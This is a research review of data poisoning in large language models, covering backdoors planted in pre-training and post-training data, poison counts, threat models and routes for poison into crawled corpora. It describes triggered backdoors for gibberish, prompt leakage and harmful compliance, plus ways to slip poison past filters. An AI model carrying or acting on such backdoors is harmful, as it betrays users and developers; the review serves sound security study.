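# Poisoning both the pre-training and the post-training data of large language models

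## Training stages, backdoors and the question of combined poison

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning system behaves in a way its developer did not intend. Developers train large language models in stages, each with its own data, which gives an attacker several places to do this. Researchers have poisoned most of these stages, but nearly always one at a time. Their results do not settle what happens when there is poison in both the first stage, which supplies almost all of the text, and a later one.

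### From web text to assistant

This section follows an imaginary model from raw web pages to a deployed assistant. Realistic sizes for it are easy to find because a few teams publish their whole training recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI this way, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) documents a 16-billion-parameter model trained on AMD chips. The example uses the Instella figures.

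Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data, 7.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, mathematics, code and science. The model learns only to predict the next token. Nobody labels passages as good or bad answers, and the corpus is too large for anyone to read more than a tiny fraction of it. A shorter run on about 100 billion more carefully chosen tokens, which developers call mid-training, then improves the model's mathematics, code and reasoning, and a further run on long documents prepares it for long inputs. Both teams count all of this as training the base model, though it includes some data of the kind used in post-training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into mid-training, and the pre-training mix of Liu and colleagues already included some data in the style of fine-tuning examples. A poisoned example written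 as a conversation could therefore enter well before anyone starts turning the model into an assistant.

That later work is called post-training. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. The imaginary model gets about 2.9 million such examples, most with the reasoning written out before the answer.

The next stage is preference learning, which uses 150,000 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair labelled "better". People can supply the labels, but the Instella data instead pairs the output of a strong model with that of a much weaker one. There are two common ways to use the pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on them directly, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse. The older method first trains a second model, the reward model,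 to score responses as the labels would, and then uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Poisoned pairs therefore affect the language model directly under DPO, but only through the reward model under PPO.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The imaginary model receives 29,800 prompts with checkable constraints, such as a length limit, writes several answers to each, and trains towards the answers that pass. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that this stage is robust to poisoned preference data almost by construction, since it uses no outside preference labels. That seems right for labels, but somebody still supplies the prompts and writes the checking programs, which leaves an attacker a smaller opening.

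### A harmless backdoor

An attacker might want a model to switch from English to German whenever a certain odd phrase appears in the input. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used this behaviour in some of their experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, partly because they could measure it in a base model without any post-training. The phrase is the trigger, and the training examples that pair it with a switch into German are the poison. The backdoor is the resulting behaviour. Because the model switches to German only when the trigger is present, a developer who tests it on ordinary prompts will see nothing odd.

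The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour. If the attacker wants the model to switch to German and it does so on 83 of 100 triggered prompts, the ASR is 83%. A high ASR alone does not establish a backdoor, because a model that answered every prompt in German would score 100% without having one. Souly and colleagues therefore also report how often the model stays in English without the trigger, and how often it does so when the prompt contains a phrase similar to the trigger.

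Papers also count successes differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, run each test prompt 32 times and, in their main results, count a success if at least one run shows the behaviour. They reason, fairly, that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But a backdoor that fires on 2% of independent attempts would score about 48% on that measure.

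Persistence is the measurable effect of the poison that remains after later training on clean data. In the German experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned a half-trained open model of 6.9 billion parameters until the ASR was near 100%, then continued pre-training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training batches. They compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them. They stress that they did not test realistic post-training, so the result is evidence only about continued pre-training.

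An attack success rate of zero after clean training may mean that the backdoor is gone, or that it is dormant: it no longer shows in tests, but an attacker could restore it more easily than plant it from scratch.

### Poison rate and poison count

Researchers state the amount of poison either as a rate, the share of a stage's data that is poison, or as a count, the number of poisoned documents or examples. Within one dataset the two are equivalent, but across stages the same rate can correspond to very different counts, because pre-training datasets are much larger than post-training ones.

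Souly and colleagues provide the main evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They pre-trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models more text, and tried to plant a backdoor that made the model emit gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents come to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Fine-tuning results were similar: for a given number of poisoned examples, raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the result.

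In the imaginary model, 250 poisoned items would make up the following shares. The stage sizes come from Liu and colleagues. The two base-model rows assume the average document length that Souly and colleagues used.

| Stage | Data | Share made up by 250 poisoned items |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.1 trillion tokens | 0.000006% |
| Mid-training | about 100 billion tokens | 0.0004% |
| SFT | about 2.9 million examples | 0.009% |
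| Preference learning (DPO) | 150,000 pairs | 0.17% |
| Reinforcement learning on checked tasks | 29,800 prompts | 0.8% |

A poison rate of 0.1% means 150 pairs in the preference data but more than four million documents in the pre-training corpus. Readers therefore learn little from a poison rate unless they know what it is a percentage of, and this can vary even within a single stage. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tune on 24,500 examples but express the SFT poison rate as a share of the 4,500 that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so their 2% is 90 examples, or under 0.4% of the whole set.

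The count rule has limits too. The largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used held 260 billion tokens, about a twenty-seventh of what the imaginary model reads. They also never trained on more than 40 tokens per parameter, while the imaginary model gets more than 400, so it is a guess whether 250 documents would be enough for it. A count also doesn't quite measure exposure. Liu and colleagues made two passes over their main SFT data but only three quarters of a pass over their preference pairs, so 250 poisoned items would act on the model about 500 times in SFT and fewer than 200 times in preference training. A long web document, a prompt with its response and a preference pair with swapped labels also differ as training examples. Nobody has worked out how many of one are equivalent to a given number of another, which makes it hard to tell whether an attacker does better by splitting a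 fixed amount of poison across stages.

### Survival, late poison and joint poison

Discussions of poison in more than one stage tend to run three questions together.

One question is whether early poison survives clean later training. Hu and colleagues tested this by poisoning the pre-training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then putting the models through clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) starts at a later stage. It inserts a backdoor by supervised training, treats the result as a released model, and follows the backdoor through another developer's clean SFT and reinforcement learning. Both designs need the later data to be clean, because any poison there would confound the measurement, so neither can show what a second poison would do.

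Another question is whether poison added after pre-training works by itself. To test this, researchers take an existing model and poison only its fine-tuning or preference data. Souly and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a released Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In such experiments, researchers assume that the starting model was clean. That is probably a safe assumption, but outsiders can't check it for most released models because the developers do not publish the pre-training corpus.

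The remaining question is whether joint poisoning, meaning poison in two or more training stages of the same model, has a larger or smaller effect than the separate effects of each poison predict. Testing this for two stages requires four versions of the model that differ only in their poison: one with none, one with only the early poison, one with only the late poison, and one with both. Without all four, researchers cannot distinguish a combined effect from a strong late attack that would have succeeded anyway.

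Suppose the early poison alone gives the German backdoor an ASR of 10% in the finished assistant, and the late poison alone gives it 20%. If the model with both poisons has an ASR of about 30%, the poisons don't interact, because each adds what it would have added alone. If the ASR is 70%, they reinforce each other, and if it is only 12%, they interfere. These verdicts compare the result with the plain sum of the two rates. A prediction that respects the 100% ceiling could be used instead, and that choice can change the verdict. Interference is easiest to imagine when two attackers, unaware of each other, tie the same phrase to different languages, one to German and the other to French.

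The fourth outcome is mutual dependence, in which neither poison has any noticeable effect alone but the two together work. It is an extreme form of reinforcement, but it deserves its own name because a developer who examined the effect of each data source separately would find nothing wrong with either and still ship a model with a backdoor. There is some evidence for it within post-training, where Sanderson and colleagues found that SFT poison and reward-model poison did little separately and a great deal together. They call that result "complementary". They use "additive" for a milder pattern, in which splitting the poison between stages works better than putting it all in one. In the terms used here, that pattern is usually reinforcement.

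Knowing whether an early backdoor survives post-training therefore does not tell us how poisoning at both stages would combine. A backdoor that stops working after clean post-training might still make a later attack easier, while a later attack would add almost nothing to a backdoor that has the same aim and survives at full strength.

### The missing experiment

Researchers have been slow to ask what happens when more than one training stage is poisoned. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long research agenda, has a section on poisoning at different training stages. It notes that pre-training, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback all use partly untrusted data. It lists as open questions which stage is the most vulnerable and whether a backdoor from an earlier stage reliably survives the later ones, but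 it does not include the question of what happens when two stages are poisoned at once.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons both the pre-training and the post-training data of one model and compares the result with each poison alone. Sanderson and colleagues came closest in June 2026. They crossed poison in SFT data with poison in preference data, all within post-training, and listed "the interaction between pre-training poison and post-training poison" as a possible extension. Later studies address other questions. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates the damage from pre-training poison to model size and training progress. Hu and colleagues review attacks on pre-training and post-training separately, and list larger models, mid-training and more flexible malicious behaviour as open problems.

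Cost is the obvious explanation, though it was a better one in 2024, when the agenda put the price of pre-training even the smallest Llama 2 model at roughly 300,000 dollars. Hu and colleagues already have poisoned and clean base models at three sizes, so testing the two poisons together would mean repeating only the post-training, with poisoned data. Post-training is normally cheaper than pre-training. For the largest Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on the base model and 9 on everything after.

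A likelier reason is that researchers disagree about whether the scenario is realistic. Hu and colleagues regard post-training data as usually private, curated and safe, which would leave an attacker who can publish web pages with no second stage to poison. Sanderson and colleagues assume instead that developers often obtain instruction and preference data from third parties and cannot always verify the data.

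## How poison could reach each stage, and who could combine attacks

Both views of access can be right, depending on the developer and the training stage. Researchers have measured how much text an outsider could get into pre-training data, but for post-training data they have mostly identified possible routes.

### Web text and pre-training

The AI company Anthropic warns that anyone can publish text that might end up in a model's training data. Getting the text into that data is harder than publishing it, because a crawler has to collect the page and the page has to pass the developer's filters.

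Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, looked for ways an attacker could guarantee that poisoned data would be collected. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some of the listed domains had expired. Whoever bought those domains could serve new images to everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards. For about 60 dollars, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images.

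Carlini and colleagues described an attack on text data that used Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot process worked through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour, and edit the article just before. Even if editors later reverted the change, the snapshot would keep it. The researchers made no malicious edits. From 18 months of edit records, they estimated that if an attacker made one well-timed edit to every English article, about 6.5% of the edits would enter the snapshot. The estimate ignores rate limits and bans, which would lower it, and repeated attempts, which would raise it. It also describes Wikipedia as it worked in 2022, before the team reported the weakness.

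Wikipedia is a small part of a modern corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and turned to the rest of the web. Their imagined attacker uses automated tools to post comments under other people's pages, without knowing which pages a crawler will collect. They call their method HALFLIFE. It estimates the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen crawled page puts poison into the finished corpus, as a product of three probabilities:

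P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

For the first term, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They estimated the other two terms without posting anything on live sites. In the archived copies, they replaced real comments with poisoned question-and-answer pairs, 37.5 words long on average, and ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3. Plain-text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Of the pages, 28.8% then passed simple rules about length, repetition and symbols, 40.4% of those passed a check for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier, so about 5.5% passed all three filters. The product of the three terms is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, roughly one page in 750.

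The filters judge whole pages, so whether a poisoned comment gets through depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with poisoned ones. Rewording the poison over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve its survival.

The 0.13% estimate looks high for two reasons. First, it counts every page that shows comments, but a separate tally by Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of such pages had a form people could use without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. Second, spam protection that runs on a website's server isn't visible in the archived pages, so some of the pages counted may block poisoned comments. However, the estimate is based on a single filtering pipeline, and a developer with looser filters would let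 more through.

Graf and colleagues then use the figure of 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues to conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. Automated commenting could do that, but the comparison favors the attacker because the 250 documents averaged nearly 1,700 tokens each, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus and would have to try more than six million pages.

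Advertisements turned out not to be a workable way to poison pre-training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because advertising networks fill the slots only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Even when they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, none of the text they could extract from the slots came from an advertiser.

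Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, a claim that one brand is better than another survived in 65% of them. In poison meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70% of the pages, but the trigger survived in fewer than 7%. So if an attack relies on the same trigger appearing at two stages, rephrasing could remove it from the first.

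### What the poisoned comments did to models

Graf and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by pre-training models of five sizes on Dolma 3 web text with added poison. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens and favoured one name in each of three pairs: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They then applied SFT to each model, using clean chat and safety examples, and measured how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table gives the increase in this rate over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

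| Model size | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | After SFT, 0.001% | After SFT, 0.01% | After SFT, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150M | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260M | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709M | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3B | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At the highest poison rate, 0.1%, the effect on the base model was about the same at every size, but SFT removed more of it from the larger models. The smallest model retained about 40% of the effect, and the two largest retained less than 15%. Graf and colleagues quote these percentages as their general result, but they match only the results at the 0.1% rate. At the two lower rates, the smallest model retained about 60% and the largest about a fifth, so larger models still tended to retain less, but the decline was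 less regular. In the largest model, a hundred times more poison made no clear difference to the effect that remained after SFT.

An effect of two or three points is small for a test with 20 held-out questions per pair of names, and it may depend partly on the poison's format. For the models in the table, the poison was written as a dialogue with the speakers labelled "User" and "Assistant", which a developer could easily filter out. Without labels, the effect after SFT was 0.1 and −0.3 points at the two largest sizes.

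This poison has no trigger and produces a general bias, so the results give little evidence about whether a backdoor would fade in the same way. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, as their agent backdoors became stronger in larger models. If clean SFT does remove most of the bias from larger models, poison added at a later stage may have little left to build on. But a preference test can't rule out that the bias is dormant.

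### Routes into post-training data

The people who write and label the examples are the obvious insiders. Like Sanderson and colleagues, *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned fine-tuning, assumes that developers often get such data from outside. It calls datasets from public repositories and outside vendors an "unverified data supply chain". Both offer this assumption as background to their experiments. It seems plausible, but it doesn't show how often developers check what a vendor delivers or how much poisoned data one dishonest annotator could get past them.

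Public datasets are the easiest route to document, because open training recipes name the ones they use. Even Hu and colleagues, who consider post-training data mostly private, trained their supposedly clean agent partly on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences that Sanderson and colleagues also used. But an outsider cannot simply add examples to someone else's dataset after its release. An attacker would have to add poisoned examples before the release, or publish a new dataset and hope that developers adopt it, perhaps because it improves their benchmark scores. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) explores that last possibility.

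Crowdsourced collections are more open. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that instruction datasets often consist of user submissions or crowdsourced work. It also cites a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues in which about 100 poisoned examples, spread over several tasks, made a model fail whenever a certain name appeared. A crowdsourced project could miss so few examples, but Wan and colleagues inserted them directly, so they did not test whether a reviewer would have caught them.

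Users of a chatbot could also try to influence it through their feedback, if the developer trains on that feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tests this with preference sets of 1,000 to 5,000 pairs, mostly with 10%, 30% or 40% poisoned. It presents these shares as moderate, suited to an attacker without privileged access whose feedback mixes with that of many honest users. The number of poisoned pairs is believable, since 10% of 1,000 is only 100, but the shares seem generous to the attacker, who would need 15,000 pairs to make up 10% of the preference data of the imaginary model in the previous section.

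Finally, developers train on text that other models wrote, such as the Instella preference pairs. A backdoor might not spread this way, because a backdoored model should give clean answers to a developer's ordinary prompts, which lack the trigger. The attacker would probably need to get the trigger into those prompts as well. A bias without a trigger, such as a preference for one car maker, would not require this step.

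### Real cases

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had already bought expired domains to poison the image datasets. Since then people have begun to publish poison openly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, generates code and prose with deliberate errors, which website owners can serve to AI crawlers in place of their own pages. Another, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages.

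Some of this material has reached public archives. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the Poison Fountain feed and 495 distinct pages from the Nepenthes maze. FineWeb, a released pre-training dataset built from Common Crawl, ends before those captures, but Nepenthes had been running since early 2025. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents from two of the 2025 crawls in FineWeb and found one page from the maze.

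They also ran the tools' output through reconstructions of four public filtering pipelines. Poison Fountain's code passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub, even though about two thirds of a hand-checked sample of Poison Fountain's code contained errors. Its prose passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of the time, depending on the pipeline. These filters check a document's form but not whether it is true. The figure for code applies only if somebody uploads the code to public repositories, because that pipeline doesn't draw on web crawls.

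This is real poison in real data, but it isn't evidence of a successful attack. Poison Fountain spreads errors rather than planting a trigger, and Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of the poisoned data.

In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who wrote a false article about his own talent for eating hot dogs and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. The chatbots in this widely repeated 2026 case most likely found the page through live web search rather than training, because 24 hours is far too short for a new training run.

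There appears to be no confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of an outsider changing a deployed language model's behaviour by poisoning its training data, at one stage or two. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because developers who don't know the trigger could easily miss a backdoor, and those who found one might not disclose it.

### Four combined threat models

A threat model describes what an attacker can reach, what they know and what they want. Four threat models matter for joint poisoning, though the third involves poison at only one stage.

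| Threat model | Access | Knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker, one trigger | Some pre-training text and some post-training data of the same model | The trigger and the poison at both stages, but perhaps not the training recipe | A single backdoor that is stronger, or needs less late poison |
| Uncoordinated attackers, different triggers | One stage each | Nothing about the other's data, budget or aims | A separate backdoor for each |
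| Upstream attacker, clean post-training | Pre-training text only | Neither the recipe nor the format of later conversations | A backdoor that still works in the finished assistant |
| Poisoned open model, later poisoned by someone else | For the first attacker, the model or its training data; for the second, a later developer's fine-tuning data | The first can't know who will fine-tune the model; the second may not know about the first | Related or unrelated behaviours |

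A lone attacker with one trigger has the hardest job, because they must choose the trigger before pre-training, get it past the filters, and later reach the post-training data of a developer who used that text. Sanderson and colleagues got their "complementary" result in a version of this case within post-training, where one adversary used the same trigger at every stage. The result therefore doesn't prove that attacks by people who aren't coordinating add up.

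Sanderson and colleagues also define the case of strangers, in which each adversary has a separate trigger and goal and knows nothing of the others. This could happen through web text, because poison in a public crawl can reach every developer who uses the crawl, and some of them may also pick up a poisoned instruction dataset from someone else. Since nobody has to plan this combination, there is no particular reason to expect the two poisons to help each other.

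Hu and colleagues study the upstream attacker, who does not know the model's architecture, its other training data or the template that formats its conversations, and who relies on the developer's ordinary clean post-training to teach the model to act as an agent. A test of joint poisoning needs a version with only early poison, and their setup supplies it. However, it lets the attacker supply a generous amount of poison, up to 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens. That would be about two million comments of the length that Graf and colleagues used. Even the lowest rate that Hu and colleagues tried, 0.0005%, would require about 10,000 such comments. An attacker who controls whole websites could publish longer documents and would need fewer of them.

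With an open model, the first attacker may not have to get past any filters. Whoever trains and releases the model controls all of its data, and a third party could publish a tampered copy. Later developers then fine-tune the model on data from whatever sources they can find. Of the three arrangements with two poisons, this one seems the easiest, because it requires neither a single attacker with access to both stages nor a crawler happening to collect the poisoned text.

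### Would an attacker need both stages?

An attacker who can poison the post-training data seems to have no use for pre-training poison. In the experiments of Sanderson and colleagues, 90 poisoned SFT examples were enough for an ASR above 90% immediately after SFT, and in the experiment by Wan and colleagues about 100 were enough. The attacker could also tailor those examples to the finished assistant instead of guessing at a training recipe months in advance. To get even a few hundred comments into a pre-training corpus, the attacker would have to try posting on hundreds of thousands of web pages, and clean SFT might then remove most of the effect.

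Early poison might reduce the amount needed later. This would help an attacker with limited late access, such as an annotator who writes only a few dozen examples or a user whose feedback is a tiny part of the total. Fewer late examples would also be harder for a reviewer to spot. Sanderson and colleagues provide some support from within post-training. Poisoned reward-model data did not work alone even at 5%, but it did after a small amount of SFT poison. Poisoned DPO data, however, worked alone once the poison rate reached 2%. No one has tested whether pre-training poison could have the same effect as the SFT poison, and it would have to survive far more clean training first.

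The objection is convincing for an attacker with free access to the last stage of training, but much less convincing for one who can add only a little data there. It doesn't apply to uncoordinated attackers, or to a poisoned open model that someone else poisons again, because nobody in those cases decides whether a second poison is worth the effort. For a lone attacker, whether early poison is worthwhile depends on how much a given amount of it reduces the number of late examples needed. Few attackers would bother if it cut the number from 100 to 90, but if it cut the number to five, a single annotator could supply them in an afternoon.

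## Pre-training poison followed by clean post-training: chatbots

Pre-training poison can help a later attack only if some of its effect survives post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe as the first experiments on this question. They poisoned models during pre-training, put them through clean SFT and DPO, and compared the resulting chatbots with unpoisoned ones. Three of the four attacks left a measurable effect, the exception being the one meant to make the models comply with harmful requests.

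### Four attacks on one training recipe

Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, following the recipe of OLMo, an earlier generation of the Olmo 3 family. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full OLMo run. In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million, were poison placed at random positions. They pre-trained a separate model for each attack at each size, so no model was trained on two kinds of poison.

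The attacker in these experiments knows nothing about the developer's post-training, including the template that separates the user's messages from the assistant's. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the poison as conversations in the templates of five other models, typed out as ordinary text. The real template uses special tokens that ordinary text does not contain. A backdoor works in the finished chatbot only if it transfers from the imitation conversations to a format that first appears in SFT.

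For SFT, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, to teach helpfulness. To teach safety, they used the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, minus those that a classifier judged unsafe. They used the same two datasets for DPO.

| Attack | Behaviour the attacker wants | Trigger | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish instead of an answer | Yes | Share of responses that another language model finds extremely improbable |
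| Context extraction | Repeating the prompt, including any private text in it | Yes | Largest share of the prompt recovered in up to 10 attempts |
| Jailbreak | Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Share of responses that a safety classifier marks as unsafe |
| Belief manipulation | Preferring one product, or getting one fact wrong | No | Share of comparisons in which the model gives the attacker's answer the higher probability |

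Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if the finished chatbot differs measurably from an unpoisoned one. This is a weak standard, because a slight bias and a backdoor that fires almost every time both meet it. The paper gives few exact rates because it shows the results for each model size and training stage in charts without printed values.

The gibberish backdoor survived best. Poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts, both after SFT and after SFT followed by DPO. Without the trigger, their answers were as fluent as those of unpoisoned models. Model size had no clear effect.

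Attackers can already get chatbots to reveal their prompts by asking in the right way, so Zhang and colleagues compared the prompt-leakage backdoor with a handcrafted request sent to an unpoisoned model. The backdoor did worse than the handcrafted request at 604 million parameters. In models with more than 1 billion, it did better, and its success rate grew faster with repeated attempts. Prompt leakage is the only one of the four attacks that appeared to work better in larger models, perhaps because they follow instructions better.

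The belief attack covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. Each comparison had 50 questions, 40 for poisoning and 10 for testing. After SFT and after DPO, poisoned models favoured the attacker's answer more often than unpoisoned models did, again with no clear pattern by size. Graf and colleagues, who used three of the same product pairs, found that SFT removed most of the effect from larger models. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured the bias only after post-training, so they can show that some of it survives but not what fraction.

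When the researchers added the trigger to harmful requests from a standard test set, models poisoned with the jailbreak attack were not measurably more likely to comply than unpoisoned ones. However, the trigger often made the poisoned models' answers incoherent.

### Two explanations for the failed jailbreak

In the first version of the paper, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor. In the conference version, they instead say that the models never reliably learned the behaviour, because it requires a coherent answer to a harmful question, which the models could not dependably give even before safety training. A higher poison rate or longer pre-training might change that.

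The revision matters for joint poisoning because the experiment can show how much clean post-training undoes only if the model had a working backdoor before safety training.

The newer explanation fits the incoherent answers, but Zhang and colleagues offer only sample outputs for the models before safety training. Measuring the backdoor's effect at that stage would be difficult. Souly and colleagues point out that a base model is expected to continue a harmful prompt with harmful text whether or not the trigger is present, because it has not been trained to refuse. The backdoor makes a visible difference only once the model refuses without the trigger, and by then safety training may already have weakened the backdoor.

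Although the attack failed, the trigger still disrupted the models' answers. This might make a later attack with the same trigger easier, because the model already distinguishes triggered prompts from ordinary ones. It might also make that attack harder, because the model would first have to unlearn the incoherent response.

### How little poison is enough

Zhang and colleagues repeated the gibberish attack, their strongest, at 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of the training tokens. At 0.01%, it worked about as well as at 0.1%. At rates down to 0.001%, or a million tokens, it clearly survived SFT and DPO in models of every size.

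They argue that an attacker could poison even 0.1% of the pre-training data. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of OLMo's pre-training data, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, which comes to roughly 0.27% of the whole. Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 is much smaller, and the same calculation gives about 0.004%. This is far below the rate in the main experiments but still above 0.001%, so the case that Wikipedia edits alone are a threat now depends on the result at 0.001%, which covers only gibberish output.

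Every model in these experiments was trained on the same amount of text, so the poison rate and the amount of poison always rose together. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models that separate the two. Their standard amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data, and at two model sizes they also used half and double that amount. They measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

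Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after training on about the same number of poisoned documents, although the larger ones had trained on far more clean text by then.

The two sets of experiments agree fairly well on how many tokens of poison are needed for a clear effect. The threshold lay between about 168,000 and 420,000 tokens for Souly and colleagues, and between 100,000 and a million for Zhang and colleagues. But Zhang and colleagues tested chatbots after SFT and DPO, while Souly and colleagues tested base models. Even together, the results don't show that 250 documents are enough to backdoor a finished chatbot.

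### The timing of the poison

An attacker who publishes web pages cannot choose when in pre-training a model will be trained on them. To test whether the timing matters, Souly and colleagues used the backdoor that switches from English to German and the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. They took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pre-training, halfway through and very near the end, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poison. They held the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model's parameters, at its low late-training value. All three checkpoints had a high ASR after four batches, or roughly 4,000 poisoned sequences. With the original learning rates, the attack took about as many batches, though the results at the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

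The density of the poison did have some effect, as the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when poison filled a larger share of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of training steps containing poison matters, as well as the number of poisoned examples. Poison scattered through a web corpus would rarely be dense enough for density to matter.

They then gave the late checkpoint five poisoned batches and finished its pre-training on clean text. The ASR fell approximately logarithmically, so each doubling of the clean training removed about the same amount. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German even for phrases that only resembled the trigger, but clean training quickly corrected most of these mistakes. An attacker might accept a somewhat weaker backdoor in exchange for this precision,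 because such mistakes are one way for a developer to discover the backdoor.

A backdoor's strength just after poisoning was a poor guide to how well it persisted. In the longer test of clean pre-training, all three poison mixtures started with an ASR near 100%. The ASR of one mixture then fell faster than that of another at first, but was higher after 3,000 steps. An experiment that poisons both stages would therefore have to measure how much of the early backdoor remains immediately before adding the late poison.

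### Backdoors that do not appear in the corpus

In the attacks so far, the trigger and the behaviour both appear in the poisoned documents, so a developer who knew what to look for could search for them. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) show that neither has to appear. Their method is meant to let the owner of a dataset detect whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both random strings of tokens, and publishes neither. The owner then adds other text to the dataset, chosen by an optimization procedure so that training on it changes a model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response would.

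Bouaziz and colleagues pre-trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on data with less than 0.005% of this text. When they entered the secret prompt, the tokens of the secret response ranked among the model's most likely continuations far more often than chance could explain. For the largest model, the probability of such a result without the poison was below 1 in 10⁵⁵. This is convincing statistical evidence that the model had learned something about the secret. Such evidence is enough for a dataset owner, but an attacker needs the stronger effect of a chatbot that reliably acts on a trigger.

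The method is not yet stealthy, as Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint that an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every piece of the poison as low quality. They left to future work whether the poison persists through post-training. Still, their result shows that a developer who searches a corpus for a suspected trigger and finds nothing cannot conclude that the model has no backdoor.

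### Poison added during fine-tuning

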